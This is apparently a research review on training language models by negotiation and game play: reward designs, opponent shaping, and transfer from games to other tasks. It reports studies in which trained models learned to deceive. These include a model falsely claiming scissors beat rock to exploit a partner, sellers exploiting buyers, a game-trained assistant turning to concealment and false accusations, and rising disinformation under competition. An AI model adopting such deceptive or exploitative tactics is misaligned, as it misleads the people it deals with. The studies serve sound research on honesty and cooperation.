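At the standard learning rate, the two larger sellers gained almost entirely at the buyer's expense, and the change in total utility was too small to distinguish from zero. At the tripled rate, about half of the seller's gain came from better contracts. Rewarding a seller for its own utility can therefore increase the total, but doesn't do so reliably. Each version was trained only once, so the difference between learning rates could partly be luck.

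A trained seller can gain at the buyer's expense even on issues that allow mutually beneficial trades. On those issues, the 31-billion-parameter seller trained at the standard rate gained 0.016 while the buyer lost 0.040, so their total fell. Sellers trained at the tripled rate began to propose detailed terms in their first message. The 12-billion-parameter model did this in 77% of negotiations, and the largest model did it in nearly all. Those opening terms were much better for the seller than the final contracts. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether this tactic caused the gains.

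They did not measure honesty or count Pareto-efficient contracts. Their reward also gave the seller no reason to walk away, because even its worst contract earned 0.3 more than no deal. A company that trained its negotiators this way would need to make sure it could accept every contract the model could sign.

### Rewarding agreement itself

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026), by Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards for agreed solutions rather than for profit. Two copies of the model discussed moral and practical dilemmas. The copies had opposing priorities, such as keeping costs low and making quality as high as possible. One copy learned, while the other stayed fixed except when the researchers updated it to match the learner. If an AI judge decided within seven turns that the copies had agreed, it scored a summary of their solution from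 0 to 5. Otherwise the reward was zero.

The score measured "Collective Agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the two sides needed fewer rounds. A different AI judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of decided comparisons. Practice at negotiating seems to have mattered, because a model trained for the same ideal without a partner became worse at resolving conflicts than the original, though the two training sets also contained different kinds of question.

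This kind of reward gives neither side a reason to lie for gain, but it can favour solutions that only sound good to both. In one dilemma, a client tells a therapist that someone else is in prison for a crime the client committed. The trained model recommended persuading the client to confess voluntarily and wrote that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", although the client could refuse. The judge preferred this answer to the original model's, partly because it faulted the original answer for promising too much by "ensuring" exoneration, which the trained model's answer also did.

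Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not measure honesty or how well the solutions served each side's aims. They acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise.

### Rewards that researchers have and have not tried

The five 2026 studies differ most in how they treat failure.

| Study | No deal earns | A deal worse than none earns | Training opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miceli-Barone and colleagues** | 0 | Its own loss | Untrained copy, or itself |
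| **Bergemann and colleagues** | 0 | 0 | Fixed GPT-4.1 |
| **Liu and colleagues** | 0 | −1 for an over-budget offer | Fixed copy with a price floor |
| **Tabacof and Joglekar** | −0.3 | No such deal exists | Two fixed GPT models |
| **Anantaprayoon and colleagues** | 0 | No such category | Copy of the current model |

A penalty for bad deals has the best support so far, because a buyer trained with one stopped exceeding its budget. The penalty protects only the model's own side.

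None of the four studies with profits or contract values to divide rewarded the joint surplus. Liao and colleagues did so in 2024, with the weight *w* set to 1, and training still worked well with human partners. But a company may not want a negotiator that gives the customer's money as much weight as the company's. A smaller weight might be enough. In the delivery example, the honest trade gives the seller a reward of 70 + 80*w* and the bluff gives it 85 + 40*w*, so the honest trade is better whenever *w* is above 0.375. Liao and colleagues point out that *w* can take any value between −1 and 1, but they tested only −1, 0 and 1.

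Another option, which none of these studies tried, would be to reward the product of the two sides' gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution. The honest trade would then score 80 × 70 = 5,600 and the bluff 40 × 85 = 3,400. Unlike the sum, the product is zero if either side gains nothing, so a model could not earn a high reward by sacrificing either side.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yin-Hsiang Liao and others, who gave an older language model a detector for false statements and a reward term to discourage them. None of the 2026 studies included such a term, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues say developers will need something like it before deploying negotiators trained this way.

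A reward for honesty would need a reliable way to detect dishonesty. When three AI judges rated the same conversations, GPT-5.2 classed about 3% of sellers as outright liars, GLM 5.2 13% and Claude Fable 5 25%. A model trained against any one of these judges could learn to mislead in ways that judge doesn't class as lying. A program that has access to the seller's true limit can catch specific lies more reliably, such as a claim that the seller can't go below $1.80 when its limit is $1.29. But it can't easily check a seller's claim that $1.95 is a fair price.

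## Can agents learn to cooperate without being exploited?

In most of those bargaining studies, the model practised against a partner that did not learn. Once many companies train their own negotiators, an agent's partners will also learn from how it treats them. They will learn to take more from an agent that always gives way, but an agent that never gives way will lose every deal that needs some trust.

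### Why ordinary training ends in defection

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as fixed, so it ignores how an agent's choices change what the partner learns. Suppose Ann is learning the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Ben currently cooperates 70% of the time after she cooperates and 40% of the time after she defects. In a long game, Ann averages 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points per round if she always cooperates and 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 if she always defects, so training pushes her towards defection. Ben learns from her in the same way, and both their scores fall towards 1 point per round.

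Ann would have learned to cooperate if Ben's choices had depended more on hers. If he cooperated 90% of the time after she cooperated and 20% of the time after she defected, she would average 2.7 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting. But Ben would gain from responding this way mainly because it changes what Ann learns, and his training doesn't account for that effect.

Piche and colleagues observed the slide in open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself and learned through GRPO, the method Good Start Labs used for Diplomacy. In the prisoner's dilemma, with Ann and Ben's payoffs and neutral labels for the moves, every model started above the score for mutual defection and gradually fell towards it. In two games about dividing goods, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before they began to play greedily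 themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models turned to greedy play without that early improvement.

One of those games, Trust-and-Split, requires players to talk. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand but 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both secretly state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Both hands and both requests then become public.

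Suppose Ann has the winning hand and asks for all ten coins. If Ben asks for none, she gets 100 points and he gets nothing. If he also asks for ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to her and 5 to him, so she loses ten times what he gains. Each player has the winning hand half the time on average, so two players who ask for nothing whenever they have the losing hand average 50 points each per round, while two who always ask for ten average 27.5.

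Ordinary training produced greedy agents, which told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

Agents learned to lie when they had a partner that believed them. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. In one published example, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and never raised the possibility that its partner was lying. GPT-5 nano accepted the same false claim in a single, more expensive run. Both deceived models are far less capable than today's best models,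 which may be harder to fool, but training would still reward any lie that worked on them.

### Why not reward the total?

An obvious remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both players' points. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, however, they got only 17.5 points to the greedy agents' 50.6, and would have done better by being greedy themselves. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in a related bargaining game, where agents trained on the sum kept cooperating with partners who took everything.

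Training against greedy partners would not necessarily fix this, because an agent rewarded for the players' total can score higher by letting itself be exploited. If Ben defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 5 if Ann cooperates and 2 if she defects. An agent trained on the total in Ann's position should therefore learn to let Ben exploit it, much as the trusting players in Welfare Diplomacy let an exploiter take their centres.

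Giving the partner's score a smaller weight doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Ann's reward is her own score plus *w* times Ben's, as in the study by Liao and colleagues.

| | Ann's reward if she cooperates | Ann's reward if she defects | Cooperating pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben cooperates** | 3 + 3*w* | 5 | *w* is above 2/3 |
| **Ben defects** | 5*w* | 1 + *w* | *w* is above 1/4 |

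If Ann gives Ben's interests enough weight to cooperate when he cooperates, she will also cooperate when he defects. To avoid this in a single round, that weight would have to depend on how he has treated her.

### Shaping what the partner learns

Researchers call a method opponent shaping if it trains an agent to influence what other agents learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known version, LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its policy to improve

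own expected score, given (own policy, partner's current policy)

whereas a LOLA agent changes its policy to improve

own expected score, given (own policy, partner's policy after its next learning step)

The partner's next learning step depends on the agent's policy, so the agent can look for policy changes that teach the partner to treat it better. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents ended up playing tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In Foerster and colleagues' scoring, each player loses 1 point per round under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents lost an average of 1.06 points per round, while pairs of ordinary learners lost 1.98.

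LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them, to predict the partner's learning step. In the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, but agents that had to infer them from behaviour did so only about 60% of the time. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each tries to shape the other without accounting for the other doing the same. LOLA is also impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

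Duque and colleagues found a much cheaper way to do something similar. An action's advantage is how much better things turned out for a player than it could have expected on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term that takes account of the partner. If *A* stands for Ann's advantages and *B* for Ben's, it weights Ann's action in round *t* by

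*A*ₜ + βγ × *B*ₜ × (γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

The bracket adds up how well earlier rounds went for Ann. Older rounds count for less because γ is below 1, and β sets the strength of the whole term.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9. In round one, Ben either cooperated, which left Ann 2 points better off than she expected, or defected, which left her 2 points worse off. In round two, Ann's cooperating has an advantage of −1 for her and 2 for Ben, while her defecting has an advantage of 1 for her and −2 for him. The bracket is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if Ben cooperated in round one and −1.8 if he defected, so the added term is either 3.24 or −3.24.

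| Weight on Ann's action in round two | Ordinary training | If Ben cooperated first | If Ben defected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | −1 | −1 + 3.24 = 2.24 | −1 − 3.24 = −4.24 |
| **Ann defects** | 1 | 1 − 3.24 = −2.24 | 1 + 3.24 = 4.24 |

Ordinary training pushes Ann to defect whether Ben has cooperated or defected. Advantage Alignment pushes her to cooperate after he has cooperated and to defect after he has defected. This benefits Ann because Ben is learning too. If he does well after cooperating with her, he will learn to cooperate more often.

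The term acts like the weight *w* in the earlier table, except that it changes with Ben's behavior. Here it is 1.62 after he cooperates and −1.62 after he defects. While it is negative, training counts Ben's losses as gains for Ann, as if she were spiteful, but this effect fades as he starts to cooperate again.

The strength of the added term, β, can be too low or too high. In this example, Ann learns to return cooperation only if β is above about 0.31. Piche and colleagues found that if β is too large, agents can raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

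Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from one they have reached. Permanent mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the term does not help agents leave once they have fully settled there.

### How well the shaped agents hold up

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to defectors. The table gives average points per round in the two games about dividing goods. Split No-Comm is like Trust-and-Split, but with three kinds of item, public values and no messages.

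| Advantage Alignment agent with | Split No-Comm: agent, partner | Trust-and-Split: agent, partner |
|---|---|---|
| **A copy of itself** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **A cooperator** | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| **A greedy agent** | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| ***Two greedy agents, for comparison*** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The agents lost very little to greedy partners and did much better with each other than greedy agents do. They also exploited cooperators somewhat, which suggests they had learned a strategy rather than goodwill. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored about 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46.

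As a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them, using the same ordinary method that had beaten GPT-OSS-120B. The new agents failed to exploit the frozen ones and learned to cooperate instead, because cooperating was their best strategy. This is strong evidence that Advantage Alignment agents can resist this kind of attacker, though a cleverer one might still exploit them.

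When Piche and colleagues instead prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

The method requires knowing Ben's rewards during training in order to compute his advantages. A developer who trains both sides in a simulation has these rewards, and the finished agent doesn't need them. But two competing companies whose agents learn from dealing with each other would not normally share them. Training can also be unstable. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, all three runs on Olmo 3, another open model, broke down into malformed text after about 400 steps.

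Advantage Alignment also has little independent support. Several researchers worked on both papers about it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce the original small-network results before running a tournament of opponent-shaping methods. Advantage Alignment did not pass their checks, so they left it out.

A newer method does not need the partner's rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent to predict how its partner would respond to each move, and then to value the result as if the two had swapped roles. An agent that always used this estimate to help its partner averaged only 0.7 points in the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, which averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues then let the agent switch to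 a hostile policy for a fixed time whenever its partner's moves had reduced its rewards too much. The ordinary learner learned to cooperate almost always, and the pair's total rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two ordinary learners. Swapping roles works only if both players have the same moves and rank the outcomes in a similar way, which would not be true of a buyer and a seller who care about different things.

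### Shaping can also be a form of exploitation

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, shows how closely cooperation and exploitation are related. They trained a network to decide, after each match, how an agent should change its policy. When the agent plays, the network uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. But when DUOS played an ordinary learner, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%.

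DUOS did this by changing its behaviour from match to match, so that the learner kept gaining by cooperating more. When the researchers replayed the games with DUOS fixed from the start at its final policy, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The skill that protects an agent from exploitation can therefore also make it very effective at exploiting simpler agents. DUOS cooperated with its equals partly because 40% of its training games were against copies of itself, with the average of both copies' scores as the reward.

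The choice of training partners mattered in Chicken too. Agents trained with two older shaping methods had practised only against ordinary learners, and they drove straight ahead. DUOS, which had learned its rule in the prisoner's dilemma, did not yield to them, so most of these games ended in crashes. The two older methods also did worse against their own copies than any other method in the tournament. Training an agent only with partners that give way is likely to cause conflict when it meets one that doesn't.

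### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues, a team at Google, argue that agents can learn to cooperate without a special learning rule if their training partners are varied enough. They trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without knowing which kind of partner it had. Each fixed strategy specified the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

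With two different learning methods, the agents came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, the agents defected. They also defected when the researchers kept the variety but told each agent who its partner was. To find out why, the researchers recreated the process in stages:

1. **Adaptation.** An agent trained only against the random strategies learned to work out, within a single game, what kind of partner it had and how best to respond. Its network no longer changed, but its play did.
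2. **Extortion.** The researchers froze this adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to behave so that the adaptive agent's best response was to cooperate even on unfair terms.
3. **Mutual cooperation.** Two extortioners then played each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, as training continued, from one game to the next.

Ann and Ben's payoffs help explain the second and third stages. Suppose Ben cooperates 60% of the time after Ann cooperates and never after she defects. In a long game, Ann does best by always cooperating, which earns her 1.8 points per round, compared with 1 for always defecting. Ben then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points. If Ann is an extortioner too, each of them earns more points by cooperating, so training makes both cooperate more.

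This also explains why the agents failed to cooperate when they were told who their partners were. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't have to learn to adapt during the game, so other agents can't extort cooperation from it. The random strategies matter throughout training because they keep agents from learning to cooperate with everyone.

In the third stage, pairs of extortioners trained with one of the two learning methods moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting.

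Weis and colleagues call the approach scalable because large language models already adapt to what they read and train on varied material. They did not test it on language models, and other results give reason to doubt that it would work there. In one of Piche and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained without the Advantage Alignment term played about half its games against older versions of itself. The agent became greedy in every run, so an agent's own past versions may not provide enough variety. The models in CoopShift, which had been through ordinary post-training, cooperated less when they could see more of the past, so adapting to a partner's record doesn't always help. Generating a suitable range of random negotiators is also a much less clear task than generating random strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, which five numbers are enough to define.

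### Punishment that stops when it fails

An agent that responds to a cheat by withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone in the group. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) instead let agents give up some of their own reward to fine one another. Each agent first trains a network to recognise which of another agent's actions would hurt it most, then fines those actions in proportion to their severity. It starts by punishing every defection it sees, but punishes less often if its fines have not been reducing defection.

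In one game, five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a shared pot. The game triples the pot and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of that point and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor more than 0.1, contributing becomes the better choice. In simulations, agents contributed fully once the fine reached 0.3, even when players had to give up a lot of points to impose it. In a version that allowed partial contributions, small contributors received 70% to 79% of the full fine.

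The method also raised the group's total in four more complicated games. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, the total in the Coin Game fell from 24.6 to 0.01, so punishment was useless without a good way to recognise defection. Reducing ineffective punishment made almost no difference among copies of the same agent, because they soon stopped defecting. But it helped against partners that always defected, where an agent that didn't do this kept lowering its own score to impose fines that had no effect.

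Two features of the design make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agents punish according to a built-in formula, so they cannot learn to leave the punishing to others, as agents could in Kramár and colleagues' study, where this weakened the sanctions. They also treat whatever hurts them most as defection. In a negotiation, that could include a low but honest offer, and punishing a partner for one could start a feud.

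Reputation is another way for groups to protect themselves. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents to judge each other from direct experience and gossip. In groups of ten playing a game about donating to others, they cooperated more than agents trained with LOLA. Cooperation declined if either source was missing. The untrained language models in *CoopEval* had made poor use of reputation, so using it may be a skill worth training. However, the agents trained here were small networks, not language models.

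### How far these games are from a negotiation

All of these methods depend on an agent knowing how its partner has behaved. Trust-and-Split makes this easy by revealing both hands after every round, so agents can discover any lie as soon as the round ends. But a buyer of real goods may never find out the lowest price the seller would have accepted. Reciprocity then becomes much riskier, because the agent may reward a partner who cheated it or punish one who was honest.

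Trust-and-Split also has no equivalent of a war or a failed deal. Players cannot walk away, and if both are as greedy as possible, they still share the coins equally. The worst outcome is that coins go to the player who values them less. Fairness is simple because each player has the winning hand about equally often and can expect the other to return a concession. Agents trained only on this game would get no practice with the lopsided disputes in which Stastny and colleagues' agents mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating.

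Some research goes beyond two players and a few moves. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a game where seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Five copies of their best agent from ten training runs, playing alongside two exploiters, scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for any number of agents, which adds a separate term for each partner.

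But shaping does not always work in larger games. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues had to use a simpler form of their learning rule because the game has too many possible positions to adjust one by one. With this simpler rule, DUOS learned much as an ordinary learner would and no longer shaped its partner.

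## Does what a model learns in games carry over to other situations?

The proposal depends on transfer, where practice at one task changes how a model handles another. A model that has learned to share coins fairly is of little use if it doesn't also act fairly when negotiating a supply contract. The worry about chess and poker depends on transfer too, since a habit of hurting opponents does no damage if it is confined to the game. Skills may also transfer when inclinations do not, and researchers have mostly tested skills.

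### Zero-sum games can improve reasoning

The best-documented transfer comes from the kind of game that the proposal would replace. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a tiny form of poker and a simple trading game against themselves. The only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Moving first is often an advantage, so training compared each result with the average for that side of that game. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning.

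After 400 steps of training on games, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no such questions. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model reached 39.7%. Liu and colleagues attributed part of the gain to ways of reasoning that the model used in both games and mathematics. Late in training, it worked through separate cases, such as folding and calling, in 72% of games, and it worked through cases in 71% of its mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions.

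Models that had already been post-trained gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason improved by 1.4. The games may therefore mainly bring out an ability that ordinary post-training also brings out.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the method by having language models invent new zero-sum games. To catch mistakes, a different model wrote its own program from the same rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two programs ever gave different results. This produced 26 new games, and changes to rules, size and presentation brought the total to 336 variants. The model being trained first imitated a larger model's play and then played against itself. The table gives the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning tests.

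| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| **None** | 45.5% |
| **Imitation on the three SPIRAL games** | 60.6% |
| **Imitation on ordinary reasoning problems** | 60.8% |
| **Imitation on the larger set of games** | 62.5% |
| **The same, followed by self-play** | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from copying a larger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. Scores were 1.7 points higher after training on the larger set of games than after training on ordinary problems, and self-play added another 2.4 points. But with Mistral-Nemo, a model from another family, scores were 5.8 points higher with ordinary problems than with games.

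The variety of games mattered more than the amount of play. With the number of recorded games held fixed, the average rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23. With all 29 families, about 1,000 recorded games gave nearly the full benefit. A developer of mixed-motive environments might likewise do better with many different disputes than with repeated rounds of one, though nobody has shown that this holds for bargaining.

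Neither project measured honesty or cooperation. SPIRAL's closest test was Truth and Deception, a game not used in training, in which the trained model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0% of the time, up from 49.6%. That is evidence of skill at the game, but little evidence of what the model would do when nobody had asked it to deceive. Both projects also used trading games in which the players valued goods differently, so a trade could benefit both players. But the reward depended only on who won, and Macé and colleagues think this kind of scoring might foster spite.

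### Does competition make a model behave worse?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, based on real product descriptions, politicians' biographies and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers with different personalities, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method made the model imitate the more popular version, and a second also trained it to predict what the readers would think.

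The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked what they wrote about items that were not used in training. The table shows how often it found problems before and after training with the second method.

| Texts with the problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales: misrepresents the product** | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections: disinformation** | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
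| **Elections: populist rhetoric** | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media: disinformation** | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| **Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour** | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most only slightly. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, reflects Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these come from different training methods. Its election figures combine results from different models.

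It is also unclear how much of the change came from competition. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate even though readers hardly preferred them to the old ones. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the decline in accuracy could be a side effect of any further training on a model's own writing. At least some of the popularity gains were real, since people comparing pitches from the trained and untrained Llama chose the trained model's 520 times out of 925.

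This experiment tested models on the task they had practised, as did the bargaining studies in which training for profit reduced honesty. It shows what models can learn from competition, but a model that exaggerates in advertisements may still answer a medical question honestly.

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model trained on games behaves outside them. They trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, including Werewolves, in which a secret minority tries to escape detection while the majority tries to vote it out. The model first imitated winning players and then learned from wins and losses. They also tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news.

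Outright lies in these conversations fell from 62% before training to 47% after imitation training and 31% after reward training. But concealment and evasive answers rose from 27% to 45% during the reward training, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

Its play changed in a similar way. When it belonged to the secret minority, it told fewer lies that the game record could disprove, but more often accused a player it knew to be innocent. These accusations rose from 22% of its speeches after imitation to 40% by the end. A habit that won games seems to have spread to ordinary conversation. A test that counted only false statements would have shown an improvement.

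Some of the cooperative skill in this study carried over too. Members of the majority learned to share what they knew and vote together, and their win rate against a model that had not appeared in training rose from 40.8% to 57.2% during the reward training. The secret minority, which relied on deception, raised its win rate from 51.9% to 74.4% against the model it had practised on, but its win rate against the new model stayed at 37.5%.

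Further practice then undid part of the benefit. Between training steps 180 and 240, the win rate on the three practised games rose from 81.1% to 85.6%, while on three new games it fell from 54.4% to 44.7%, so a developer who watched only the training score would have seen no reason to stop.

AI-LieDar tests honesty, so He and colleagues could not tell whether the training made the model more likely to threaten, punish or reject a fair deal. SPIRAL, GameSmith and Moloch's Bargain didn't test for these behaviors either. It is plausible but unproven that training on competitive games makes a model aggressive in other situations.

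### What carries over from negotiation and cooperation?

Duffy (2026) runs Good Start Labs, the company behind the Diplomacy training run described earlier. In *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, he reports that training Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy improved its performance by over 10% on other games, such as Wordle, a word game, and Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together. He reports that the model also did better on Tau2, which tests customer-support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, an IBM test of tasks such as monitoring industrial equipment.

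Duffy attributes the gains to practice at keeping track of context, adjusting to new priorities and communicating strategically. But the model may have become better at operating software, as it did in the earlier run, and an agent that changes airline bookings needs that skill too. GameSmith's results suggest also testing the same model after an equal amount of training on ordinary problems. The company also has a commercial stake in the result. Even if the gains are real, getting better at rebooking flights doesn't show that a model will avoid needless disputes.

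Practice at one kind of negotiation does not always help with others. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each of six two-party tasks, then tested every copy on all six. Transfer was strongest between the two price-haggling tasks, Craigslist and Marketplace. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. But although the copy trained on Marketplace scored 0.838 on that task, it was on average no better than before at the other five. Training on scheduling meetings substantially lowered scores on Craigslist and on a job-interview task.

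The most encouraging evidence about cooperation comes from *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members discuss each move and then vote. A larger model wrote arguments for cooperating, and Qwen3-14B learned to imitate them. The researchers then put 100 copies of the trained model into Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents need both sugar and spice, are short of one, and have to trade in pairs. Either agent can break a trade after agreeing to it.

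| | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Encounters that ended in a completed trade** | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| **Deaths from old age, not starvation** | 13% | 85% |

The trained agents cooperated in a new setting even though the prompt told both groups to act as exploiters. However, they dealt only with copies of themselves. The researchers had also removed retaliatory reasoning from the training examples and kept examples in which the larger model cooperated whatever its opponents did. Agents that always cooperate do very well together, but Welfare Diplomacy showed how much a single exploiter can take from a trusting group.

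The trained model had also learned to persuade. In the team game, adding one trained agent to four untrained ones raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation reached 38%. Hsing and colleagues trained the model by imitation, so their results don't show that rewarding a model for its outcomes in mixed-motive games would have the same effect.

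### Partners the agent has never met

Melting Pot, an older benchmark for small reinforcement learning agents, tested whether trained agents could cope with unfamiliar partners and situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models in a public contest, reported in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a language model acts as game master and decides what happens after each player's move.

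The contest used five kinds of story. In one, workers can force their boss to raise wages if enough of them strike, but anyone who strikes loses that day's pay. In another, two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, and their elders also have to satisfy people at home. The other three were about friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, and contestants on a reality show.

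Each entry played in two roles. As a resident, it controlled most of the players, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. As a visitor, it had to fit into a group that already had its own way of doing things. Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers scored the agents on 14 hidden ones with new partners. Most of the hidden scenarios rewarded cooperation, but some included partners with whom cooperation was a mistake.

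The 25 teams averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline designed to act rationally. Scores were typically 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, while the worst were poor at restraining others who behaved badly. Agents also lost track of their goals or acted selfishly when they were programmed to cooperate.

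These scores are weak evidence about today's models. Every team had to use Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it, such as its memory and prompts, so the contest did not test training. Its method is more useful than its results, especially because only new partners and new scenarios could have revealed overfitting. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting is the reason.

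### A model may be responding to a word

A game with a new story and new partners can still contain a clue from the old one. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds of Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. They then changed the presentation in steps, first removing the game's name, then rescaling the payoffs without changing the incentives, and finally replacing the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square".

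| How often the model cooperated | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named game, original labels** | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Unnamed game, rescaled payoffs, original labels** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **"Circle" and "Square"** | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models almost always cooperated when one of the moves was called "Cooperate". With neutral labels, their play became erratic. The smallest model defected in the standard prisoner's dilemma but cooperated when the researchers presented the same payoffs as an ordinary task, so it probably recognised the game and reproduced the textbook answer. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

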